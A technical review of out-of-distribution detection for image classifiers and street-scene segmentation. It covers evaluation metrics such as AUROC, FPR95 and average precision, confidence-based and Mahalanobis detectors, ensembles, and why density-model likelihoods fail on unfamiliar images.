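# Out-of-distribution detection for image classifiers and segmentation models

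## What a detector is asked to do and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution detection deals with inputs for which a trained model has no correct answer. An image classifier learns a fixed list of classes and assigns one of them to every image, even when the object shown is not on the list. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019), which presents a test suite for driving scenes, gives the example of a tiger on the road. The segmentation network had no tigers in its training data and labelled the animal "person" with high confidence.

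An out-of-distribution detector warns a system, such as a self-driving car, when an input may be unlike the training data, which the predicted label alone would not reveal. It computes a number for the image, or for each pixel, and raises a flag when the number crosses a threshold, so that the system can stop or hand over to a human. Inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different source are called out-of-distribution (OOD). In most benchmarks, the OOD images show classes that were absent from training. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, dates the term "out-of-distribution detection" to 2017.

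### From an image to a score

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, write a classifier as two functions, one after the other. The first makes up most of the network and turns the image into features, a long list of numbers that describes it. The second is a single last layer, which turns the features into logits, one raw number per class. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities:

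p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Suppose the network knows three classes and produces a logit of 4 for "person", 1 for "car" and 0 for "road". The probabilities are about 94%, 5% and 2%. They must sum to 1, so no probability is left for "none of these". They also depend only on the gaps between the logits, so logits of −6, −9 and −10 give exactly the same probabilities. The network will therefore classify an image of a tiger as a person with about 94% probability if the "person" logit is three units above "car" and four above "road", even if all three logits are low.

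Semantic segmentation classifies every pixel in an image. Most of the networks in this field train on Cityscapes, a collection of European street photographs with 19 evaluation classes. A network trained on it outputs 19 logits per pixel and assigns each pixel the class with the highest logit.

A detector needs a score and a threshold. *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) scores an image by its largest softmax probability, after some adjustments, and flags the image if the score is at or below the threshold, so a low score means "unfamiliar". *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) uses the negative of the largest probability, so a high score means "unfamiliar". The choice of sign makes no substantive difference, but anyone comparing papers has to check which convention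 each one uses.

Detectors differ mostly in how they compute the score. Classifier-based detectors use the trained classifier's confidence, or the distance between its features for an input and its features for the training images. Density models estimate how probable an image is under the training data and flag improbable ones. Reconstruction methods train a network to reproduce its input, which should work well for familiar inputs and badly for unfamiliar ones. Yang and colleagues treat distance-based methods as a separate family, but these methods can also be grouped with the classifier-based ones because the distances are usually computed from a classifier's features.

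### What counts as unfamiliar

Yang and colleagues describe the data as a joint distribution P(X, Y) over inputs X and labels Y, and distinguish two ways it can shift. Covariate shift changes P(X) but not the labels, as when the same classes appear in fog, through another camera or as cartoons. Semantic shift introduces new classes, which changes P(Y) and therefore P(X) as well. A classifier for cats and dogs can still label a cartoon cat correctly, but any label it gives an aeroplane will be wrong.

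So the two shifts call for opposite behaviour. Most users want a classifier to keep working in fog, so a detector that flags every foggy cat is a nuisance, but refusal is the only good outcome for the aeroplane. Yang and colleagues therefore treat semantic shift as the main target, though they allow exceptions. The owners of a medical classifier, for example, may want it to answer only for images just like its training images and to reject any whose appearance has changed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, another survey (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), describes a newer "full-spectrum" protocol that makes the usual preference explicit by requiring the model to reject new classes and still classify known ones whose appearance has changed. Researchers still disagree about exactly where to draw the line, and this has led them to re-examine the image test sets.

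*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis et al., 2021) defines an anomaly in a street scene as an object that fits none of the class definitions in the training data, so a car in a novel colour does not qualify. Even under this strict definition, some cases are ambiguous, such as whether a rickshaw is a kind of car. The data sets' annotators label such pixels "void", and the evaluation ignores them.

Researchers also grade unfamiliar inputs by difficulty, calling those that resemble the training classes near-OOD and those that don't far-OOD. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, a common set of tiny photographs in ten classes, including trucks, a pickup truck from the hundred-class CIFAR-100 is a near case and a photographed house number is a far one. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the distinction. Li and colleagues use general similarity, while Lu and colleagues use the degree of covariate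 shift. The second criterion doesn't quite fit the pickup truck, which differs from the training data in its class.

Some related tasks use similar scores and are easy to confuse with OOD detection. Misclassification detection looks for wrong answers on familiar inputs, such as a blurred cat that the network labels as a dog. Open-set recognition also has to reject new classes while classifying the known ones, and Yang and colleagues regard it as essentially the same problem with different conventions. Its benchmarks usually split the classes of one data set into known and unknown, while OOD benchmarks bring in other data sets, and its conventions discourage extra training data. Industrial defect detection looks for scratches and similar flaws on a known product, and normally has no classes to tell apart.

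A detector must also not make the classifier worse at its original task. Some methods retrain the network, which could improve detection but make the labels on familiar scenes less accurate. Blum and colleagues therefore report both the detection results and how well each network still segments normal Cityscapes images.

### AUROC and the two meanings of FPR95

At any threshold, the detector misses some unfamiliar inputs and flags some familiar ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To show this trade-off across all thresholds, researchers call one group "positive" and plot the true positive rate (the share of positives that the detector recognises) against the false positive rate (the share of negatives that it mistakes for positives). This plot is the ROC curve, and AUROC is the area under it. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD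 input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ID input. A detector that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUROC is the same whichever group counts as positive.

FPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, depends heavily on which images count as positives. Liang and colleagues treat in-distribution (ID) images as positives. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID images, and FPR95 is the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) images it wrongly accepts. Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD images as positives. They set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of OOD images, and FPR95 is the share of ID images it wrongly flags. Lower is better in both cases.

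Nearly equal FPR95 values can measure different errors. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues report that the plain softmax baseline has an FPR95 of 34.7% against cropped images from TinyImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 34.9% for the same baseline on CIFAR-10 over several unfamiliar sets. The first figure means that the detector missed about a third of the unfamiliar images, while the second means that it raised false alarms on about a third of the CIFAR-10 images. The networks and test sets also differed.

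Papers still differ on which samples count as positives. Of two from May 2026, *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* treats familiar samples as positives, while *What Information Matters?*, which deals with graph data, counts familiar samples flagged as OOD as false positives. Lu and colleagues describe the first convention as the common one for images. Segmentation benchmarks use the second and set the detection rate for anomalous pixels at 95%.

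Anyone with a set of familiar images can find the threshold that accepts 95% of them. Finding the threshold that catches 95% of anomalies requires a sample of anomalies, and a threshold chosen on that sample may miss far more than 5% of the anomalies that appear later.

### When anomalies are rare

A detector that, at some threshold, catches 95% of anomalous pixels and falsely flags 5% of the rest looks good on both FPR95 and AUROC. Its FPR95 in the segmentation sense is 5%, and its AUROC is 0.95 if we draw the ROC curve as straight lines through that single point.

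We can apply this to two data sets for which Chan and colleagues list the percentages of anomalous, normal and void pixels. Fishyscapes Lost and Found consists of real street photographs with small objects on the road. In its validation set, 0.23% of pixels are anomalous and 81.13% are normal. RoadAnomaly21 consists of web photographs with objects such as animals and unusual vehicles, and 13.83% of its pixels are anomalous and 82.17% are normal. The remaining pixels in each are void. The calculation below is per million pixels.

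| | Fishyscapes Lost and Found, validation | RoadAnomaly21 |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous pixels | 2,300 | 138,300 |
| Normal pixels | 811,300 | 821,700 |
| Anomalous pixels flagged (95%) | 2,185 | 131,385 |
| Normal pixels flagged (5%) | 40,565 | 41,085 |
| Share of flagged pixels that are anomalous | 5% | 76% |

The last row gives the precision. The detector has the same error rates in both columns, but on Fishyscapes nineteen out of twenty flagged pixels are false alarms. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 reflects this, because both are built from rates computed separately for in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, so the relative sizes of the two groups don't affect them.

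AUROC also barely rises when low precision is corrected. To raise precision on Fishyscapes to 50% at the same true positive rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.27%, an eighteenfold improvement. The AUROC of the single-point curve would rise only from 0.95 to 0.97. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for image analysis, includes a similar simulated case, with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of only 0.32. In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) warned that ROC plots can mislead on imbalanced data, because readers misjudge how many false positives a low false positive rate produces when there are so many negatives.

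Average precision (AP, also AuPRC) is the usual remedy. It is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall (the share of anomalous pixels caught) as the threshold is lowered. Blum and colleagues rank methods by AP because they consider ROC-based metrics unsuitable for such unbalanced data, and Chan and colleagues also use it as their main pixel metric.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, object to the general form of this argument. They show that the two metrics are close relatives. Pick an anomalous pixel at random and set the threshold t at its score. Let FPR(t) be the share of normal pixels above that threshold, F(t) the share of all pixels above it, and π the share of pixels that are anomalous. Then, on average over the anomalous pixels:

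AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AP = 1 − (1 − π) · E[FPR(t) / F(t)]

F(t) is small near the top of the ranking, where the detector has flagged few pixels, so dividing by it gives false alarms there more weight. Swapping two neighbouring pixels that are in the wrong order raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AP more the higher the pair sits. Class imbalance alone is therefore no reason to prefer AP, and the choice should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. McDermott and colleagues argue that when a miss does more harm than a false alarm, the metric should favour corrections at low scores, however unbalanced the data.

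A car approaching an obstacle presumably needs a detector that works well at high recall, whereas AP gives more weight to performance at low recall. This seems to me the better argument for reporting FPR95 alongside AP, as segmentation benchmarks usually do. The two metrics can differ sharply.

In the tests by Chan and colleagues on the Fishyscapes validation images, SynBoost, which compares each photograph with a synthetic redrawing of it, reached an AP of 64.9%. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far features lie from those of the training classes, reached 32.9%. The Mahalanobis detector did better on FPR95, with 8.7% against 30.9% for SynBoost. SynBoost ranks many anomalous pixels at the very top but ranks at least one in twenty below almost a third of the normal pixels. At the threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels, the shares in the table imply a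 precision of about 3% for the Mahalanobis detector and under 1% for SynBoost, which is too low for either to be much use to a driver.

The second formula also implies that random scores give an AP of π, the share of anomalous pixels, because FPR(t) then equals F(t). Excluding void pixels, π is about 0.3% on the Fishyscapes images and 14% on RoadAnomaly21. The softmax baseline has an AP of 5.6% on Fishyscapes, about twenty times chance, and 28.0% on RoadAnomaly21, only twice chance. AP values from different data sets are therefore comparable only when the share of anomalous pixels in each is also reported.

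These metrics all count pixels, so large objects affect the score more than small ones. Anomalies in RoadAnomaly21 cover from 0.5% to 40% of an image, so one large animal can count as much as eighty small obstacles, and a detector can miss the small ones with little effect on its score. Chan and colleagues therefore add metrics that count connected regions. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) similarly questions whether AUROC and FPR95 are enough for safety-critical uses of object detection, where systems draw boxes around objects. It credits a detector with finding an unknown object only if the detector marks it as unknown and the box overlaps the true one with an intersection over union above 0.5.

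## Classifier confidence and feature distance, 2015–2018

The obvious OOD score is the classifier's confidence, its largest softmax probability, which would work if it dropped whenever an image showed none of the listed classes. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, found that confidence can stay near 100% on images in which people see nothing recognisable. They produced these images with an evolutionary algorithm that altered images at random and kept an altered image whenever the network gave it a higher probability for some class than any earlier image had received. Starting from random pixels, the algorithm needed fewer than 50 generations to find static that a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence.

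A network trained on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the classes was 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image that scored 99% or more. Nguyen and colleagues then evolved small formulas that generate regular patterns, and after 5,000 generations the median rose to 88.11%, about the same as for natural photographs. Many of these patterns contained some detail typical of the class, such as red stitching on a white background for "baseball". To score highly, an image only needed features that separate baseballs from the other 999 classes, so it did not have to show a whole baseball.

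Retraining didn't solve the problem for the MNIST networks. Nguyen and colleagues added the fooling images to the training data as an extra class, and the retrained network learned to recognise them, but the evolutionary algorithm then found new images that fooled it. Repeating the process over many rounds gave the same result.

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) tried to detect images that fool a classifier by looking at all the logits together. A real photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits for other sharks and large fish, whereas an image evolved to make the network see a hammerhead usually raises one logit without the related ones. The paper's method, OpenMax, averages the logits of the correctly classified training images in each class. It then fits a Weibull distribution, which is used to model extreme values, to the largest distances between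 those images and their class average. For a new image, this distribution gives the probability that its distance from a class average is abnormally large. OpenMax lowers the top logits accordingly, adds the amount removed to a new "unknown" class, and recomputes the probabilities. It rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is too low.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs, 15,000 photographs from unused categories and 15,000 fooling images. It handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax with the best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. The fooling images made up half of the unfamiliar inputs, so the total is weaker evidence of how well OpenMax handles ordinary photographs of new objects. Bendale and Boult also acknowledge that OpenMax may miss an unknown class closely related to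 a known one. For example, an unfamiliar species of shark produces much the same pattern of logits as a familiar one.

### The maximum softmax probability

Fooling images are the product of a search against the network, so they don't reveal how well confidence works on unfamiliar images that nobody has optimised. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested this directly. Their score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

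MSP(x) = max_k p(y = k | x)

Hendrycks and Gimpel treated a low maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a sign that an image was unfamiliar to the classifier. To test this, they trained a classifier on one data set and mixed its test images with images from elsewhere. The table gives most of their image results, including the average MSP on the unfamiliar images. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with showing how to build test sets from existing data.

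| Training data | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Average MSP on unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 0.96 | 86% |
| MNIST | notMNIST (printed characters) | 0.85 | 92% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 0.90 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | SUN (photographs of scenes) | 0.95 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 0.97 | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN | 0.91 | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 0.88 | 77% |

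The MNIST classifier gave pure noise an average confidence of 91%, which is far too high if confidence is supposed to be the probability of being correct. The AUROC was still 0.90, because detection only requires familiar images to score higher than unfamiliar ones, and the classifier was usually even more confident about real digits. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the high confidence to the exponential function in the softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

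Most of these pairs are easy, since photographs of scenes don't look much like CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. The paper's weakest result came from text. A network trained to tag parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles reached an AUROC of 0.80 against tweets but only 0.61 against weblogs, whose style is closer to the newspaper's.

### ODIN: temperature and a small change to the input

Liang and colleagues improved on this baseline without retraining the network. Their detector, ODIN, adds two steps before it reads off the largest probability.

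1. It divides every logit f_i(x) by a number T, the temperature, so that the probabilities become S_i(x; T) = exp(f_i(x)/T) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)/T). Ordinary softmax has T = 1, and ODIN often uses T = 1,000.
2. It computes how a change in each pixel would affect the largest of these probabilities, S(x; T), and moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that increases it. The altered image is x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log S(x; T)).
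3. It runs x̃ through the network with the same temperature and takes the largest probability as the score. As with MSP, a low score means "unfamiliar".

The class label still comes from the original image, so ODIN leaves the classifier's accuracy unchanged.

Temperature helps because it changes which differences between logits matter. Liang and colleagues approximate the score at high temperature with two quantities. U₁ is the average gap between the largest logit and each of the others, and U₂ is the average of the squared gaps. The score rises with

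U₁ − U₂ / (2T)

In their measurements, familiar images had a larger average gap, U₁, which raises their scores. But among images with the same U₁, familiar ones also tended to have a larger U₂, which lowers their scores, probably because some classes resemble each other. A dog photograph gets a high logit for "dog", a fairly high one for "cat" and a very low one for "truck", so the gaps are uneven. A large T makes the U₂ term negligible, so the score depends mainly on U₁.

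Suppose a dog photograph has logits of 10 for "dog", 9 for "cat" and 0 for "truck", while an unfamiliar image has logits of 5, 1 and 1. At T = 1 the dog scores 0.73 and the unfamiliar image 0.96, so MSP ranks them in the wrong order. The top logit exceeds the others by an average of 5.5 for the dog and 4 for the unfamiliar image. At T = 1,000 the scores are 0.33455 and 0.33422, which differ only slightly but are in the right order. Raising T much above 100 brought little further improvement, because the average gap already determines the score almost entirely. ODIN is therefore closely related to the later max-logit and energy scores, which use the logits directly.

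The change to the input works differently. For a small ε, it raises the logarithm of the score by about

ε · ‖∇_x log S(x; T)‖₁

which is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Liang and colleagues found that this sum tended to be larger for familiar images, even when they compared familiar and unfamiliar images with the same initial score. The same small step therefore lifts familiar images further and widens the gap. If ε is too large, the approximation breaks down and detection gets worse.

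The gains on far-OOD images were large but uneven. For a DenseNet, a common network design, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on cropped TinyImageNet images, the FPR95 (here the share of OOD images wrongly accepted) fell from the baseline's 34.7% to 4.3%. For a Wide ResNet, another design, it fell less, from 38.9% to 23.4%. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on resized TinyImageNet images, it fell from 82.2% to 44.3%.

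ODIN helped much less on near-OOD images. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the share of CIFAR-100 images accepted fell from 57.1% to 47.2%. When the two data sets were swapped, it fell only from 81.8% to 81.4%. Liang and colleagues also trained a DenseNet on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and tested it on the other 20, where ODIN reduced the error only from 84.1% to 81.1%. They illustrate one reason with images of an apple, from a known class, and a red pepper, from an unknown one. The network's outputs for the two images were very similar, so adjusting the softmax could do little to separate them.

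ODIN also needs values for T and ε. Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each OOD data set and chose the values that worked best on them. Developers can't do this for a deployed system because they don't know which unfamiliar objects it will meet. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out that this tuning also produces a separate ε for every OOD data set in the benchmark, and proposes a way to choose ε without OOD images.

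Liang and colleagues checked whether settings tuned on one unfamiliar dataset work on another, and for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet they mostly did. Settings tuned on random noise gave the same 4.3% error on cropped TinyImageNet as settings tuned on TinyImageNet itself. The worst settings for resized TinyImageNet, tuned on cropped photographs of scenes, gave an error of 14.9% instead of 7.5%. These results are reassuring about the choice among those datasets, but results were much worse in tests with a different kind of tuning data, described below with the Mahalanobis detector.

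### Why confidence can grow far from the training data

MSP and ODIN both assume that a network is less confident about unfamiliar inputs. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks, a very common type, instead become highly confident when the input moves far enough away. A ReLU outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. Networks built from ReLUs and linear layers divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within each region, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant, f(x) = Vx + a.

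The proof takes an input x and multiplies it by a growing number α. The path from the origin through x can't keep switching regions forever. There are finitely many regions, and since each is convex, the path can't leave one and come back. Beyond some value of α it therefore stays in a single region, where the gap between the logits of classes k and l is

α · (v_k − v_l) · x + (a_k − a_l)

with v_k and v_l the rows of V for the two classes. For the winning class k, the first term grows in proportion to α while the second stays fixed. Every gap between the winner and the other classes therefore grows without limit, and the winner's probability approaches 1. With two classes and no constant term, a gap of 1 gives a probability of 0.73. Multiplying the input by ten raises the gap to 10 and the probability to 0.99995.

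The theorem holds for almost every starting input unless some region has two classes with identical rows in V, which is very unlikely in a normally trained network. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 1,000 doesn't remove the problem, because the input has to move further before the probability gets close to 1, but the limit is the same. ODIN's change to the input doesn't remove it either, because it moves the input toward higher confidence.

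Hein and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't directly apply to real images, which can't move arbitrarily far because their pixel values have a fixed range. They therefore multiplied images of random noise by the smallest number that gave 99.9% confidence, then moved the pixel values back into the valid range. For ordinary networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still had a confidence above 95%.

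They also searched for small changes to noise images that would make the networks more confident. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on the altered images was 100%. The AUROC of the confidence score fell from 0.827 for the unaltered noise to 0.035, meaning that the altered noise almost always scored higher than real CIFAR-10 images.

Confidence can still be useful for ordinary photographs. The same CIFAR-10 network reached an AUROC of 0.850 against SVHN. The theorem concerns inputs multiplied by a large number, and photographs of new objects are not produced that way. It does rule out a general guarantee that confidence falls with distance. Hein and colleagues prove such a guarantee for radial basis function networks, whose outputs depend directly on the distance between the input and the training examples. Far from all the examples, these networks give every class nearly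 the same probability.

### The Mahalanobis detector

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, brought distance into finished classifiers by measuring it between features. For each class c, their detector computes the mean μ_c of the features f(x) over the training images. It also computes one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which describes how the features vary around their class means. The score is

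M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The Mahalanobis score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean, so a score far below zero indicates an unfamiliar input. Dividing by the covariance adjusts for how much each feature normally varies. If two uncorrelated features have variances of 1 and 100, a deviation of 10 adds 100 to the squared distance for the first feature and only 1 for the second.

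Lee and colleagues justify the shared covariance with a link to softmax. If the features f(x) of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with its own mean and a shared covariance Σ, the log density for class c contains the term −½ f(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f(x). This term is the same for every class, so it cancels when we compute the class probabilities. The remaining terms are linear in the features, as in a softmax classifier. The Mahalanobis score keeps the cancelled term, which helps determine whether the features are plausible for any class.

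Gaussian features with a shared covariance lead to a softmax classifier, but the converse need not hold, and Lee and colleagues claim only that a trained softmax classifier might have such features. As evidence, they assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance and got about the same accuracy as with softmax. This shows that the means and covariance capture what separates the known classes, but unfamiliar images could still have features close to one of the means.

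The full detector also changes the input slightly to raise M(x), as ODIN does for the softmax score, and computes a distance at several layers of the network. The final score is a weighted sum over these layers, Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x). Logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier, learns the weights α_ℓ from examples of familiar and unfamiliar images.

These additions account for much of the improvement. Lee and colleagues tested a ResNet, another common network design, trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the unfamiliar images and the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones. MSP caught 32.5% of the unfamiliar images and ODIN caught 86.6%. The Mahalanobis distance at the last layer alone caught 54.5%, rising to 92.3% with the input change, 91.5% with several layers and 96.4% with both.

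In the main experiments, the tuning data consisted of 1,000 images from each familiar and unfamiliar data set. Tuning on unfamiliar images is a more serious problem here than it was for ODIN, because the logistic regression learns to separate familiar images from the same kind of unfamiliar images that appear in the test. Since such images may not be available in practice, Lee and colleagues repeated the tuning with adversarial images, which are familiar images altered slightly to make the network mislabel them. The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that the ResNet detectors caught under each kind of tuning.

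| Training data and unfamiliar set | MSP | ODIN, tuned on the unfamiliar set | ODIN, tuned on adversarial images | Mahalanobis, tuned on the unfamiliar set | Mahalanobis, tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 32.5 | 86.6 | 40.3 | 96.4 | 75.8 |
| CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | 44.7 | 72.5 | 69.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN (scenes) | 45.4 | 73.8 | 70.0 | 98.9 | 98.1 |
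| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 20.3 | 62.7 | 12.2 | 91.9 | 41.9 |
| CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | 20.4 | 49.2 | 33.5 | 90.9 | 70.3 |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN | 18.8 | 45.6 | 31.6 | 90.9 | 56.6 |

Lee and colleagues describe their Mahalanobis detector as robust to tuning without unfamiliar images, and say that it outperforms ODIN even when only ODIN is tuned with them. The comparison with ODIN holds in the TinyImageNet and LSUN rows but not in either SVHN row. For CIFAR-100 against SVHN, tuning without those images lowered the Mahalanobis detector's score by 50 percentage points and put ODIN below MSP. The Mahalanobis detector beat ODIN in every row when both used the same kind of tuning data, so the distance is useful information. However, the figures above 90% for CIFAR-100 depend on having examples of the unfamiliar set in advance.

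Lee and colleagues found that distances computed at early layers often separated TinyImageNet and LSUN from CIFAR-10 better than distances at the last layer. Early layers mostly respond to simple properties such as edges and textures, so the detector may be picking up differences in how the images were cropped or resized. Such differences would be of little help in detecting a new object photographed by the same camera. The table also lacks the harder pairing of CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100, where ODIN had gained little.

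### Dropout and ensembles

Another approach compares several predictions for the same image, on the assumption that they will disagree about something unfamiliar. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. Normally all the units are on after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching them off at random and runs the image through the network many times, so each pass gives slightly different probabilities. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gave this method a theoretical basis by showing that a network with dropout before every layer of weights is mathematically equivalent to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process. A deep Gaussian process is a Bayesian model, which assigns probabilities to many possible functions instead of settling on one, so the spread of the predictions estimates how uncertain the model is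 about the right function.

A deep ensemble gets its different predictions from several separately trained networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposes this method as a simpler alternative to Bayesian methods and evaluates its uncertainty estimates on data sets up to the size of ImageNet. It requires training and running every network in the ensemble, while Monte Carlo dropout trains only one network but runs it many times per image.

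Averaging the predictions gives one set of probabilities, p̄, and its entropy measures how spread out they are. Entropy is H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log₂ p_k, which is 0 bits when one class has probability 1, and 1 bit when two classes have probability 0.5 each. With M predictions p₁, …, p_M, the entropy of the average splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + I

The first part, the expected entropy, is the average uncertainty within each prediction. The second, I, is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network (or dropout pass). It measures how much the predictions disagree and is zero when they are all identical. The table gives an example with two networks and two classes.

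| Probabilities from network 1 | Probabilities from network 2 | Entropy of the average | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The first two rows have the same average probabilities, so MSP and total entropy are the same for both. In the first row, both networks spread their probability across classes, as they might for a blurred photograph of a familiar object. In the second, each network gives a fairly high probability to a different class, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. Mutual information is higher in the second row, and a high value marks an image as unfamiliar.

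Neither entropy nor mutual information will flag the case in the third row, where both networks confidently give an unfamiliar object the same wrong label. Nguyen and colleagues had already found that this can happen. They evolved images on one network and tested them on another with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Some of the images received at least 99.99% confidence from both networks, while others fooled only the first.

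The theorem about ReLU networks doesn't settle whether an ensemble would do better. Far from the training data, each network's confidence in some class approaches 100%, and the problem shows up in an ensemble only if its networks predict different classes. Hein and colleagues state that dropout and ensembles can't be used for OOD detection. This seems too strong as a general rule, because they base it on a 2017 study of disease detection by Leibig and colleagues, and their own main comparison covers only single networks. Researchers have since disputed whether the networks in an ensemble still disagree as the amount of training data grows.

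## Density models and why likelihood failed, 2018–2021

The detectors in the previous section depend on a classifier, which needs only the information that separates its classes. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) describe an extreme case, a classifier that solves its task perfectly using a single pixel. It would be confident about any image in which that pixel had a familiar value. A detector based on a density model instead uses p(x), the distribution of whole training images, and needs no labels. It treats an image as unfamiliar when log p(x) is low. Christopher Bishop proposed such a detector in 1994, and by 2018 neural networks could compute p(x) for small photographs and generate convincing new ones.

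Many of these models treat pixel values as continuous, so p(x) is a density rather than a probability. A density can exceed 1, and only its integral over a region of possible images is a probability. Much of the later argument depends on this difference.

### How a network computes p(x)

A normalizing flow learns an invertible function f that turns an image x into a list of numbers z of the same length. Training adjusts f so that the images, once transformed, resemble draws from a standard Gaussian distribution p_z. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of any image:

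log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The last term, the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. If x is a single number and f(x) = 2x, f maps an interval of width 1 to an interval of width 2. Both intervals hold the same probability, so the density at x is twice the density at f(x).

Computing that determinant for an arbitrary network would be very slow, so flows use coupling layers. A coupling layer leaves half of its input unchanged and uses that half to compute a scale and a shift for each number in the other half. The layer is easy to invert, and its volume term is the sum of the logarithms of the scales. Glow, the flow in most of the experiments below, stacks many such layers.

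Autoregressive models such as PixelCNN predict the values in an image one at a time, each from the values before it:

log p(x) = Σ_d log p(x_d | x_1, …, x_{d−1})

An image therefore scores highly if each value is easy to predict from the earlier ones.

Researchers often report likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower number means a higher likelihood. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, because it has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each.

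### Higher likelihood for house numbers

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on one data set and measured the likelihood of images from another. Fashion-MNIST consists of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table gives average bits per dimension.

| Glow trained on | Training images | Test images from the same data set | Unfamiliar images |
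|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

The model trained on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles gave SVHN's house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training images. The gap between the two test sets was 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits (2,290 nats) per image. Choi and colleagues independently found the same reversal, with an AUROC of 0.075 for Glow's likelihood on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on SVHN to 0.925 but lower it to 0 on random noise, which the original score detected perfectly.

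Nalisnick and colleagues also found the reversal in PixelCNN and in a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image to a short code and models the image from that code. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models barely changed the reversal, and it was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have prevented it. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images. Images of a single constant colour received the highest likelihood of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model.

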